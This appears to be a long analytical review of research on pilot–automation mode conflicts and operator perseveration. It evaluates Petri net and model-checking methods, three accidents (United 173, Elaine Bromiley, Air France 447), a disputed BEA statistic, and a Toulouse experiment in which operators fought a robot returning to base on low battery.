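All ten pilots noticed the second conflict, but three did not stay within 500 feet of the target altitude. According to the abstract, every participant also detected the third conflict. The pilot-by-pilot results show that only eight did, because one pilot did not react and another never reached the speed that triggers the conflict. Only one pilot reported understanding what the autopilot had done. The others said it had failed, although they had correctly explained the same behavior during training.

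### Why the three conflicts turned out differently

Pizziol and colleagues explain the differences mainly by what the pilots were doing at the time. During the initial climb, the pilots were entering one air traffic control instruction after another into the autopilot panel, and in the debriefing they described their workload as high. Near 11,000 feet, they had little else to do and were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to level off, so they noticed when it went past the target altitude. The researchers explain the third conflict by the autopilot's logic. Two hidden rules acted together, and a pilot had to recall both to understand why the aircraft was flying level.

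The experiment did not test these explanations, though they are plausible. Every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, and the researchers did not vary the workload within any of the three situations, which they acknowledge as a clear limitation. They also came up with the explanation for the third conflict after seeing the results.

The scoring also contributed to the differences. In the first conflict, a pilot failed by climbing more than 100 feet above the assigned level, which takes six seconds at 1,000 feet per minute. In the second, the aircraft was 800 feet below the limit of 11,500 feet at the disconnection, and would reach it in 32 seconds at the programmed 1,500 feet per minute. In the third, an aircraft flying level would be 500 feet above its planned descent path after 30 seconds. The recorded times roughly fit these limits. In the third conflict, the pilot who acted after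 25 seconds succeeded, while those who acted after 27 and 40 seconds did not. The only pilot to solve the first conflict took nine seconds rather than six, which was probably still fast enough because an aircraft needs a moment to start climbing.

The number of solved conflicts therefore partly reflects how much time each situation allowed. But lack of time does not explain why eight pilots remembered nothing unusual about the first conflict, or two of the failures in the second, where the pilots began a relevant action within nine seconds and still missed the altitude. According to the paper, they only had to press the autopilot button.

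### What the model predicts and what it assumes

The model identifies mode changes that may produce a conflict but does not estimate how often they will. The authors decided in advance that the experiment would support the model's prediction if at least one pilot in each situation failed to resolve a conflict that had occurred.

They add that the method produces no false positives, because it reports only conflicts that may remain unsolved. That is true almost by definition, since nearly any conflict may remain unsolved. A stronger test would have included automatic mode changes that the model rates as harmless and checked that pilots handled them better. The authors also acknowledge that the model may miss conflicts. All three situations followed the first pattern, in which the automation changes state by itself, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about canceled commands or side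 effects.

The model also depends on an assumption about what pilots notice. All three mode changes appeared somewhere on the display, so in the authors' terms they were unseen rather than hidden. But the analysis treated the near-overspeed change as hidden because the authors judged its display to be poor. If they had assumed that pilots would notice the red figure, both tokens would have moved and the program would have found no conflict. Designers face the same judgment whenever they work from a written requirement. For example, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a rule that a robot must notify its operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations. A figure that turns red could count as notification, even though eight trained pilots missed one.

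A second assumption is that pilots know how the autopilot works and what its feedback means. The training was designed to make this true, but the assumption still failed in the third conflict. Most of the pilots saw that the aircraft had stopped descending and concluded that the autopilot was broken. Their token belonged neither at "descent" nor at "level off", and the model had no place for "something is wrong with this machine". The authors proposed a later version in which feedback would leave the pilot's token in an uncertain position, since the pilot might have understood the change, missed it or misinterpreted it.

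The model calculates nothing further once the tokens have separated. It does not represent elapsed time, workload, or the actions a pilot might try next. It represents the three conflicts in the same way, yet seven pilots solved one of them and only one pilot solved each of the others. The authors accept that only experiments can show what pilots do after a conflict begins. Their own experiment recorded when pilots reacted and whether they succeeded, but they did not report whether anyone kept repeating an action that was not working, so it provides evidence about how conflicts start but little about perseveration.

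### Checking a machine against a mental model

An earlier method starts from the operator's mental model, which is their idea of how the system behaves. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes both the automation and this mental model as state machines, meaning lists of possible states with rules for moving between them. In a process called model checking, a program then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which the two no longer match.

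Rushby tried it on the MD-88 case. In the mental model, an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. The actual autopilot will level off if the capture is armed or if the aircraft is already in the capture phase. Rushby therefore required the following to hold at all times:

capture active in the mental model = (capture armed) or (autopilot in capture phase)

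On a late-1990s computer, the program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that broke the rule. It was the same sequence the captain had followed: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

The search was most useful for checking proposed fixes. Leveson and Palmer had analyzed the same case by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude. The program found that under this design, pressing altitude hold would disarm the capture, which the pilot would not expect. Rushby changed that, and the program found a third problem: a pilot who pressed the capture button again during the capture phase would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would still level off. Another change removed this last mismatch between the pilot's expectations and the autopilot's behavior. Rushby did not know whether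 this simplified autopilot matched the real one, so the result demonstrates the method but does not certify a design.

Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby's approach requires assumptions about what the pilot believes. Rushby's answer is that the aim is to find designs that violate reasonable expectations, which does not require knowing any individual pilot's beliefs. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, suggest taking a generic mental model from training manuals. The Petri net model also makes assumptions about the pilot. It represents a pilot who knows the rules but misses an event, whereas Rushby's basic model represents one who keeps track of events but has simplified the rules. The captain of the MD-88 could have been either. The pilots in the third simulator conflict fit neither description well, because they had learned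 the rules and noticed the event but failed to connect them.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful operator by letting the operator's mental model change to the wrong state at random. When a light showed whether the capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action, no action led to a surprise. But Rushby states that the method does not cover excessive demands on attention, and these seem to have overwhelmed the pilots in the first simulator conflict.

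### Formal methods since the simulator test

Later researchers have tried to make the operator in these models more realistic. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014) combined model checking with a simulation of the pilot. They applied both to an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which an earlier version of Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. Both methods found the surprise, and the simulation also found other surprises that the same logic could cause.

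Cui (2024), in *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, allows the operator's belief to be vague by giving each possible state a degree of belief between 0 and 1, instead of using a single token. Cui's example is a gearshift in Fiat Chrysler cars that springs back to the center after every movement, so its position does not show which gear is engaged. The gears are ordered park, reverse, neutral, drive, so a driver in neutral who pushes the lever up once, expecting park, gets reverse. Confusion of this kind led to many accidents and the recall of more than 1.1 million vehicles. Cui's program counts an error when the engaged gear differs from the one the driver believes in most. It found the neutral-to-reverse mistake in 1,000 random simulations of ten steps each, which took 25 seconds. Unlike Rushby's search, random simulation can miss a rare sequence.

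Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, report that it is still difficult to obtain an accurate mental model from a real operator and that few formal models handle uncertainty. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) notes that most formal work still relies on fixed or idealized models of people, and proposes learning the model instead. Other recent work predicts how often people will make mistakes, which the Petri net could not do. In *Validation of a formal method for human error rate prediction* (2025), predictions based on model checking agreed with the error rates in an experiment on medical prescription software, especially when the researchers left out planning errors.

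An operator can also expose a flaw by doing nothing. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) analyzed an aircraft system that asks the pilot to agree or disagree when it classifies a sensor as unreliable. The analysis found a two-step failure in which the pilot did not answer and the system kept using the bad sensor, although a reliable one was available.

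Engineers have also moved some checks from the design stage into flight. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitoring programs that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The researchers proved mathematically that the monitors' code was correct. The monitors use data that the drone's other components publish, which can reveal a missing GPS signal. But the near-overspeed climb was dangerous because of what the pilot had not noticed, and a monitor would need some estimate of the pilot's knowledge to detect that.

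## What perseveration is and how it differs from justified persistence

In the Toulouse group's first simulator study, a pilot mistook a waypoint for the refueling area and kept circling it until the fuel ran out. The group calls this perseveration, a term Neisser introduced in 1895. Neurologists use it when patients continue or repeat a response after the reason for it has gone. *We Move or Are We Moved?* (2022), a review of semivoluntary movements, notes that researchers still disagree about how to classify perseveration.

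In 1982, Hall, Fragola and Wreathall used "perseveration" for operators sticking with a decision without checking it, even when new information directly contradicts it. In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues connect this use to the medical one, arguing that stress, fatigue or overload can briefly cause the same kind of inflexibility in a healthy operator as in a patient with frontal lobe damage.

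### Three kinds of perseveration

Dehais and Hodgetts's team relies on a classification that Sandson and Albert published in 1984:

- Continuous perseveration means prolonging or repeating a movement without a break, as when a patient who has to draw one loop keeps drawing loops. It is most common after damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement.
- Recurrent perseveration means giving an earlier response to a new stimulus. A patient who has just named a picture of a key may call the next picture, of a comb, a key as well. Sandson and Albert linked it to damage toward the back of the left hemisphere.
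- Stuck-in-set perseveration means holding on to a category or framework that no longer fits. Sandson and Albert linked it to frontal lobe damage and to poor executive functioning, the mental control that lets people plan and change strategy.

Stuck-in-set perseveration matters most for operators, as the circling pilot shows. The pilot's movements were sound, and each turn made sense for someone who believed they had just missed the refueling area, but that belief never changed. An operator can therefore perseverate while doing something different every minute, as long as each new action is based on the same mistaken belief.

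Some cases fit less neatly. In the slides *Approche neuroscientifique de la persistance dans l'erreur*, Dehais uses a list of "fixation errors" from De Keyser and Woods (1990). Some operators cannot make up their minds, some repeat the same wrong sequence without apparent control, and some trust their strategy so much that they ignore or disbelieve alarms. Dehais pairs each error with a symptom of frontal lobe damage, matching the repeated sequence with perseveration of movement. These pairings rest on resemblance, and behaviors that look alike can have different causes.

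### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists commonly assess stuck-in-set perseveration with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from 1948. In Schmerwitz and Kopp's online version (*The future of neuropsychology is digital, theory-driven, and Bayesian*, 2024), the screen shows four key cards: one red triangle, two green asterisks, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. On each trial, the participant matches a new card to a key card by color, shape or number. The computer reports whether the match was correct but not which rule applies, and the rule changes from time to time. In the version used in *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility* (2026), it changes without warning after ten correct matches in a row.

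Schmerwitz and Kopp illustrate the scoring with a short sequence:

1. The participant matches a card by shape, and the computer reports that this is correct.
2. The rule changes. The participant matches by shape again, choosing the asterisks, and the computer reports an error. This is not perseveration, because the participant had no way of knowing about the change.
3. The next card also has asterisks, and the participant matches by shape once more. This is a perseveration error, because the computer has just reported that shape is wrong.
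4. The next card has circles, and the participant matches it by shape too. This is another perseveration error, although the participant has pressed a different key.

Schmerwitz and Kopp gave the test to 489 students, who were more likely to make errors like the one with the circles than errors like the repeated asterisks. The researchers' explanation is that seeing the same shape again reminds people that it has just failed. If this carries over to operators, a failing strategy should be harder to recognize when its details keep changing.

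Some evidence links the card test to flying. In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which pilots who made more errors on the test were more likely to continue a simulated landing in bad weather when they should not have. But the correlation was with total errors, not just perseveration errors, so it could reflect general ability or concentration. The test is also an uncertain guide to individuals. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7 between people's scores on two occasions, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

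The test gives a clear standard for perseveration. The participant keeps using a rule that has failed, even though another rule would work and they have just received the information needed to abandon the old one. An operator in a cockpit or an operating room may not get such a clear signal.

### Attention, plans and sunk costs

Target fascination, plan continuation error, "get-home-itis" and tunneling overlap, but they describe different parts of what goes wrong. Dehais's slides list them on one line, as if they meant much the same thing.

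Unlike perseveration, which describes what a person does, attentional tunneling describes where their attention goes. The operator focuses so heavily on one display or task that they miss other important information. This happened to the Eastern Airlines crew who were absorbed by an indicator light while their aircraft descended. They could have been investigating the light sensibly, trying one thing after another, and still have missed the descent. An eye tracker can provide evidence of tunneling, but it cannot show whether the person's strategy has stopped working.

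A plan continuation error is a decision to continue with the original plan when changed conditions call for a different one. Operators can make this error even when they have noticed every change. For example, a pilot can watch fog close over the destination, discuss it with the passengers and fly on. In a simulator study that Dehais describes, a strong tailwind and a late change of runway cut 25 nautical miles from an airline approach to Hamburg. The aircraft could not be ready to land in time, so the correct response was to climb away and try again, but half of the pilots persisted with the landing.

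Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action partly because of what has already been lost on it. A pilot who attempts a third landing because giving up would waste the fuel used on the first two is escalating, unlike one who tries again because the runway lights have just come into view. An observer on the ground would see the same maneuver in both cases, so we need some evidence of the pilot's reasons to identify escalation.

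### Knowing and not knowing

In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais and colleagues distinguish unconscious perseveration, in which the operator is caught in the wrong strategy without realizing that anything is wrong, from conscious perseveration, in which a clear-headed operator takes a risk and decides to go on. They expect a warning to help only in the unconscious case, since an operator who has chosen to go on will probably ignore it.

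The same paper does not separate the two in its evidence. In one study it cites, people in a brain scanner had to decide whether to land. Their decisions became riskier when money was at stake, and the paper describes the worst performers as both risky and perseverative. But someone who accepts a bad bet for money is not necessarily perseverating. They may understand the situation and value the outcomes differently from the researchers.

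Behavior alone does not show whether someone is perseverating. In the landing experiment in Dehais and colleagues' *GHOST*, two pilots who kept trying to reach a fogbound airfield said in interviews afterwards that they had knowingly flown badly to test the simulator. Without the interviews, they would have looked like the pilot who was obsessed with landing.

Many cases fall between perseveration and justified persistence. For example, an operator may hear a warning and repeat it correctly but not understand what it means for the plan.

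### When persistence is a failure

Most persistence is not a failure at all. A pilot who abandoned every approach at the first gust would rarely land, and first attempts at difficult tasks often fail for reasons that a second attempt corrects. Calling persistence a failure is reasonable if three things were true at the time:

- The action had stopped working, or its cost had come to outweigh what it could still achieve.
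- A better alternative existed.
- The operator had usable evidence of both.

Evidence can be treated as usable if a competent person with the same training, instruments and time could have been expected to notice and understand it. Its presence somewhere on the display is not enough, but the operator need not have noticed it. If that were required, nobody could persevere unknowingly. Whether evidence meets this test can be hard to judge, as with the near-overspeed display that eight trained pilots missed in the Petri net study.

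Hindsight makes this condition the easiest to get wrong. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how clearly the signs pointed to that outcome. Investigators also start from accidents. Dehais quotes a 2013 figure that crews decide to land in 83 percent of unstabilized approaches, in which the aircraft is not properly set up for landing. Crashes are rare, so most of these decisions break a rule without causing harm, and only the few that end badly are likely to be described as perseveration in the literature.

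*Momentary lapse of control* gives three well-known disasters as examples: United Airlines flight 173, the death of Elaine Bromiley and Air France flight 447. They meet the conditions to different degrees.

### United 173: the crew knew the number

On December 28, 1978, a DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear came down with a thump and only the nose gear showed a light confirming that it had locked. The crew circled at 5,000 feet to investigate and to prepare the cabin for a rough landing. About an hour later the engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed six nautical miles from the airport, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the official US investigation, attributed the crash to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to it because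 he was preoccupied with the landing gear and the emergency preparations.

*Momentary lapse of control* explains that the pilots forgot to check the fuel gauge. The cockpit recording, which AVweb's *Close-Up* reproduces with clock times, contradicts this. The crew talked about the fuel repeatedly:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:12 | The crew reports a gear problem and begins to hold, with about 13,300 pounds of fuel |
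| 17:44 | The captain agrees that they will land at about 18:05 and does not want to hurry the cabin crew |
| 17:46 and 17:48 | The first officer asks about fuel twice; both times the answer is 5,000 pounds |
| 17:50 | The captain plans on another 15 minutes; the flight engineer objects that this will leave them very low |
| 18:02 | The flight engineer reports about 3,000 pounds, "and that's it" |
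| 18:03 | The captain tells air traffic control that they have 3,000 pounds and need a few more minutes |
| 18:06 | The captain decides to land; an engine is already failing |

The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute. At 17:50, the captain wanted to plan a landing 15 minutes later with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds left, but the 5,000 pounds on board would have fallen to about 1,700 by then. At 18:03, the remaining 3,000 pounds would last less than 14 minutes, even if the gauge was exactly right. When the first officer warned that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. The captain had the fuel reading but had apparently not worked out how long the fuel would last.

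The crew also had a clearly better alternative, which was to land. The weather was good, and indicators on the wings showed that the main gear was down and locked. In that case, the flight manual allowed a landing at the captain's discretion. The NTSB concluded that the captain could have attempted a landing once a call to the airline's maintenance staff ended, about half an hour before the crash.

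United 173 therefore meets all three conditions, though it is hard to say exactly when it first met them. Holding was sensible at 17:15 and indefensible by 18:02. The flight engineer's objection at 17:50 made the evidence usable, and this judgment does not depend on hindsight because the objection came before the accident. Plan continuation error describes the case well. Tunneling fits less well because the crew kept looking at the information that should have changed the plan.

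### Elaine Bromiley: many techniques and one goal

Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a clinic on March 29, 2005, for routine sinus surgery. After she was anesthetized, the doctors could not fit a breathing mask into her throat, could barely get air into her lungs and could not see her larynx well enough to insert a tube. Anesthetists call this "can't intubate, can't ventilate", and guidelines for it already existed. *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005) found that two consultant anesthetists and a surgeon kept trying to insert the tube while her blood oxygen stayed at or below 40 percent for about 20 minutes. She died on April 11.

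The alternative was to open an airway through the front of the neck. According to Harmer, this would have been very easy for clinicians with the necessary skills, and staff had made the equipment available. Harmer concluded that the doctors had spent too long on intubation and "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time".

This is the strongest of the three examples. The doctors changed instruments and methods rather than repeating one movement, but every attempt was aimed at getting a tube down the throat. Stuck-in-set perseveration would look like this outside the laboratory. The falling oxygen level showed that the attempts were failing, and the guidelines specified what clinicians should do next.

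Some of the supporting evidence may reflect hindsight, because theatre staff told Harmer after the patient had died that they were surprised nobody had opened her neck. A timeline that her husband, Martin Bromiley, compiled from Harmer's report and the inquest evidence is stronger evidence because it describes actions during the emergency. One nurse announced that the tracheostomy set was ready, and the doctors ignored her. Another arranged an intensive care bed, then canceled it after seeing how the consultants reacted. Harmer could not be certain that a surgical airway would have saved the patient, but the doctors' behavior can still be called perseveration because an alternative can be better even if it might not work.

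### Air France 447: was the evidence usable?

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigation bureau, the BEA, as saying that the autopilot disconnected, some flight protections changed, and the pilots made control inputs that destabilized the aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, so two copilots were at the controls. The copilot flying the aircraft made mostly nose-up inputs and, Insurance Journal (2011) reported, kept the nose-up command despite new stall warnings. The aircraft climbed 3,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

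Pulling the nose up was not working, and lowering it, the standard way out of a stall, would have been a better response. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and the pilots never mentioned it. *Momentary lapse of control* counts more than 70 warnings and treats the case as a failure to hear them.

It is much less clear whether the crew had usable evidence. The cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines whether a wing stalls. Some instruments had just failed, so the crew could have mistaken another alarm for part of the same fault. According to RNZ, the BEA also found that the pilots lacked the training to deal with the hazard, which Air France rejected. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*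 (2012) describes a possible reason for many of the pilot's nose-up inputs. The flight director, a display guide that shows a pilot how to steer, may have been showing commands to raise the nose. Even with this, the BEA could explain most but not all of the inputs.

We now know that the warning was correct and the flight director was misleading. The pilots had about four minutes to work this out, at night, with readings that disagreed. They certainly persisted in a failing action, but it is doubtful that they had usable evidence that it was failing. If they did not, we can learn more from the accident about displays and training than about a rigid state of mind.

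None of these three cases involved an operator and an automated system competing for control. The United captain and the surgical team had no automation counteracting their actions, and the Air France autopilot had disconnected. These cases count as conflicts only under Dehais's broad definition. If they are examples of perseveration, then perseveration can occur without the kind of conflict studied in the robot experiment.

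### The 40 percent figure

The Toulouse group has also used a statistic to show how deadly this behavior is. Two of its papers, published nine years apart, attribute the figure to a "recently published" BEA report without giving a title, and their descriptions of what the report measured differ. The source is probably BEA's *Objectif : destination*, a study of accidents in France from 1991 to 1996.

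| Source | Behavior | Deaths it is said to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dehais and colleagues, *GHOST* (2003) | Perseveration | More than 40 percent in civil aviation crashes |
| Tessier and Dehais (2012) | Attentional tunneling | More than 40 percent in light-aircraft crashes |
| BEA | Strong determination to reach the destination | 41.5 percent in general aviation in France |

The 2003 version is far too broad, because general aviation is mostly private and club flying and excludes the airlines. The 2012 version describes the aircraft more accurately, but the BEA did not measure attention. It searched its database for accidents to pilots flying by visual reference who had shown a very strong wish to arrive. It judged this from what was at stake in the trip, such as a business meeting or a journey planned long in advance. It found 60 accidents, which killed 100 people, 98 of them in bad weather.

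The percentage is uncertain because the BEA's figures are inconsistent. The BEA gives an average of 265 accidents and 48 deaths a year in general aviation, then compares its cases with totals of 1,325 accidents and 240 deaths. Those totals are exactly five times the averages, but the study covers six years. Six average years would have 288 deaths, which would lower the share to about 35 percent. If the total of 240 is right, the yearly average must be wrong.

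Even the correct percentage would not show that determination caused the deaths without knowing how many equally determined pilots arrived safely or turned back. The BEA states that it had no count of flights that diverted to another airfield. Its finding that risk rises as the destination gets closer is also weaker than it looks. The last 30 percent of the route had 39 percent of the accidents, but the 20 percent before it had 35 percent, which is a higher rate per mile.

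French investigators still treat the problem as real. In their review of accident reports published in 2024, summarized by AeroVFR (2025), "objectif destination" appears in a heading beside the pressure of carrying passengers. The category is reasonable for pilot training, but it does not measure perseveration. The original 60 accidents even include some in which the pilot gave up on the destination and damaged the aircraft while landing in a field. The BEA counts ten of these in its text and seven in its summary table, and none was fatal.

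## Evidence that conflict leads operators to persevere

The claim that conflict makes operators persevere is based on two Toulouse studies, published in 2003 and 2012. Both put operators into conflicts but had no comparison condition without one. Researchers could test the claim by giving similar operators the same task with and without a conflict.

### A fuel problem in a simulator

The earlier study, which Dehais and colleagues describe in *GHOST*, was a preliminary test with ten pilots in a research simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight plan at a constant altitude and then land on instruments. The difficulty was managing fuel, which meant using refueling areas along the route. The researchers report that the pilots who got into a conflict did not find the right way out and became more entangled as time pressure grew, even though the instruments displayed all the information they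 needed.

The only pilot described in detail is the one who circled the wrong waypoint. Each time the fuel level failed to rise, the pilot turned back to try again and grew more stressed.

The pilot who kept circling is a vivid example of perseveration but weak evidence about its cause. The paper does not report how many pilots got into a conflict or how many of them persevered, so we cannot calculate a rate. This pilot got into the conflict by misreading the map, and a pilot who has misread the situation may be more likely to go on misreading it, with or without a conflict. The pilot's stress also grew while circling, so persistence may have caused the stress rather than resulted from it.

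The pilot's plan conflicted with the amount of fuel on board, not with automation, and nothing in the aircraft resisted the pilot's control inputs. To study conflict between operators and automation, the group needed a machine that would act against its operator.

### Thirteen operators and a low battery

The 2012 experiment used a real ground robot driving outdoors. Dehais and colleagues recruited 13 defense staff from an aerospace institute in Toulouse, all of whom had operated robots before. They sat in a closed room with no view of the robot and followed it on a 24-inch screen. The upper part of the screen showed a panoramic video, and the lower part showed a map, a message panel, the robot's status and mode, and the current stage of the mission.

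Each participant practiced handling the robot for 20 minutes. The researchers then explained four possible hazards: a low battery, a communication breakdown, a loss of GPS and a failed ultrasound sensor. They told participants to let the robot return to base immediately if its battery was low. Participants practiced detecting and managing each hazard once, and the researchers checked that they understood the procedures.

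The mission lasted about four minutes and had four stages:

1. The robot drove itself to the search area.
2. It scanned the area for the target, a black metal object about a meter long with red stripes.
3. When the robot was near the target, a message asked the participant to take manual control and compare the short texts on its front and back. To read them, the participant had to bring the camera within 1.5 meters.
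4. While the participant was doing this, an experimenter triggered the low-battery event, and the robot began to return to base by the shortest route.

Three things changed on the screen. The battery icon turned orange, with the words "Low battery" below it. The mode display changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice. The mission stage changed from "Search Target" to "Back to Base". Participants had 50 seconds to detect the failure.

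The robot rolled away whenever a participant let go of the joystick, but nine of the 13 kept taking it back to the target. These nine said afterwards that the robot's behavior had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or any other change on the screen. The other four said they had quickly noticed the failure and decided to let the robot go.

| During the low-battery stage | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
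|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above rest, beats per minute | 16.77 | 3.21 |
| Fixation time on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas of the display looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| Participants who looked at the battery indicator | 0 | 4 |

The last row matters most because it supports what people said in the debriefing with a record of where they looked. The researchers ran no statistical tests on the four who let the robot go because there were so few. Their tests compare the other nine with themselves at earlier stages of the mission.

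Nine of the 13 operators (69 percent) persisted, but the 95 percent Wilson interval, a range suited to proportions from small samples, runs from roughly 42 to 87 percent (author's calculation). The true share of such operators who persist could therefore plausibly be below half or almost nine in ten. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, and not for the fact that everyone came from one institute and faced one event on one robot.

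Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that some of the perseveration may have occurred by chance, and explain that an outdoor robot needs many technicians and specialized participants with little time. They also consider the single event a limitation. The other three hazards were included to keep participants from expecting a low battery and could not have produced an authority conflict.

The behavior seems to qualify as perseveration, because letting the robot go was the better course and four people with the same training quickly found the evidence for this. Whether the conflict caused it is much less certain.

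### The proposed chain of causes

In their discussion of the results, the researchers suggest an explanation that we can set out as five claims:

- The robot's return to base creates a conflict with the operator's goal of reading the target.
- The conflict causes stress.
- Stress narrows the operator's attention to the video.
- Because of this narrow focus, the operator misses the alerts.
- Without the information in the alerts, the operator keeps taking the robot back.

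The paper's introduction puts the steps in a different order, in which perseveration first takes up most of the operators' mental resources and their attention then narrows as a result. The experiment can't show which order is correct, because the measurements of stress, narrowed gaze and persistence all come from the same stage of the mission.

The conflict itself is not in doubt. The doubts begin with what it did to the people in it.

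### From conflict to stress

The nine participants who persisted had a higher heart rate during the conflict than while identifying the target. But their heart rate was already rising before the conflict, as it was higher during identification than in either of the first two stages. Without a group that kept working on the target without a conflict, we can't tell how much further it would have risen anyway. The four participants who gave way can't serve as that group, because they had stopped steering.

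Surprise is another possible cause. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilots*, Kinney and O'Hare gave pilots engine failures and stalls in a simulator, some with a warning in the briefing and some without. Heart rate rose more after an unexpected engine failure than after an expected one. The unexpected failure also impaired the pilots' flying and their visual scanning of the cockpit. No pilot crashed after the expected failure, but only 54.5 percent landed safely after the unexpected one. The higher heart rate and poorer scanning resemble the results of the robot experiment, even though an engine failure involves no automation with an incompatible goal. The robot's departure was both a surprise and the start of a conflict, so either could explain the participants' reaction.

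There is better-controlled evidence that incompatible signals from a robot demand mental effort. *Misleading Robot Signals in a Classification Task Induce Cognitive Load* (2022) uses data from an experiment in which people sorted objects by color while an on-screen humanoid robot turned its head toward the correct bin or the wrong one. Each person saw both kinds of cue, which allows a comparison that the Toulouse experiment lacks. According to the paper, the wrong cues produced stronger signs of mental conflict in recordings of brain activity, and closer coordination between regions involved in mental control and in attention.

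This supports only part of the Toulouse explanation. The robot on the screen could not move the object or stop anyone from choosing a bin, and the study measured mental effort rather than stress. Researchers usually interpret this brain rhythm as a sign of a person applying more control to deal with a distraction. If the same happens in conflicts over steering, a brief conflict might make an operator more alert to what is wrong. A conflict lasting most of a minute could have a different effect, but the study did not test this because its trials lasted only a few seconds.

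### From stress to narrowed attention

During the conflict, the nine spent more of their time looking at the video, looked at fewer areas and switched between areas less often. Dehais and colleagues attribute this to stress, arguing that the visual demands at the center of the participants' gaze had not increased since the identification stage. But they did not measure those demands. Participants had to maneuver around a stationary target before the conflict, and once it began they also had to retrieve a robot that left whenever they let go of the joystick, which may well have required more watching.

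Participants were already focusing more on the video before the conflict. The video's share of fixation time rose at every stage of the mission, and participants looked at fewer areas during identification than during either of the first two stages. Much of this was due to the task, since they could read the target only through the video.

The rate at which operators moved their gaze between areas did not change significantly between the search and identification stages, then fell during the conflict. This fall is harder to explain as a continuing trend, and is the best sign in the data that the operators' attention changed in a new way when the robot left. It does not show that stress was the cause, because the experiment did not vary stress separately from the conflict.

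The four participants who let the robot go are a poor baseline for normal attention. Once they had given way, they no longer had to steer and were free to look around the screen. Their average of 7.75 areas may therefore reflect where they looked after making the right decision. We would need gaze data from the seconds before they released the joystick to find out how they reached it.

### From narrowed attention to missed alerts

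The four people who looked at the battery indicator were the same four who let the robot go. If looking and letting go were unrelated, an exact match would occur by chance only once in 715 times (author's calculation). Even in this small sample, failing to look was closely tied to persisting.

The conflict is hard to blame for the failure to look, because the mode display flashed twice as the event began, before a participant could have spent any time struggling with the robot. Anyone who missed the flash did so because of where they were already looking. The orange icon and the new mission stage lasted longer, so a struggle could have kept participants from noticing those.

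The researchers deliberately triggered the event at a crucial point in the task and predicted that participants would miss the alerts. A useful comparison would show other participants the same alerts at the same moment while the robot stayed where they had put it. If most of them also missed the low battery, absorption in the task would be enough to explain the result. The group's 2011 robot trial had a control group, but its members also faced the conflict because the trial was testing a remedy.

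The two groups of participants also differed before the conflict began. The four who later gave way had a lower heart rate during the search and identification stages. In all three earlier stages they spent less time on the video and looked at more areas, and in the first two they switched their gaze more often. Dehais and colleagues take this as a sign that individual differences may predict who will persevere. The gaze differences also suggest an explanation that does not involve the conflict, which is that someone who regularly looks around the display is more likely to see an icon turn orange.

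The researchers also mention the possibility that operators often miss an automated system's first failure when they have competing goals. The robot was responding correctly to its battery, but a participant who had missed the alerts could have mistaken its behavior for a failure. Each person faced only one such event, so we don't know whether the nine would have persisted a second time.

### From missed alerts to persistence

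In the experiment, all the participants who are reported to have noticed that the battery was low gave way. This counts against the paper's claim that operators in conflict will do anything to reach their goal. To test that claim, the researchers would have needed participants who understood the danger and still refused to give way.

Not knowing why the robot left may be enough to explain the persistence. A participant who believes that a robot is working properly and has left in the middle of a task has a good reason to bring it back. The causes could then run in the opposite direction from the proposed chain. The participant would concentrate on the target, miss the alerts, and not understand why the robot was leaving. The participant would then resist, and the struggle would raise the heart rate. Missing the alerts would thus turn a brief incompatibility into a long conflict.

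But the robot's behavior was also evidence of a low battery, since the participants had learned that a low battery would send it back to base, and it kept trying to leave. In up to 50 seconds, none of the nine checked the battery indicator. Ignorance explains why they took the robot back once, but it explains less convincingly why they did not investigate after several attempts. According to the Toulouse hypothesis, they did not investigate because the effort of winning the conflict displaced the effort to understand it. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but did not test it.

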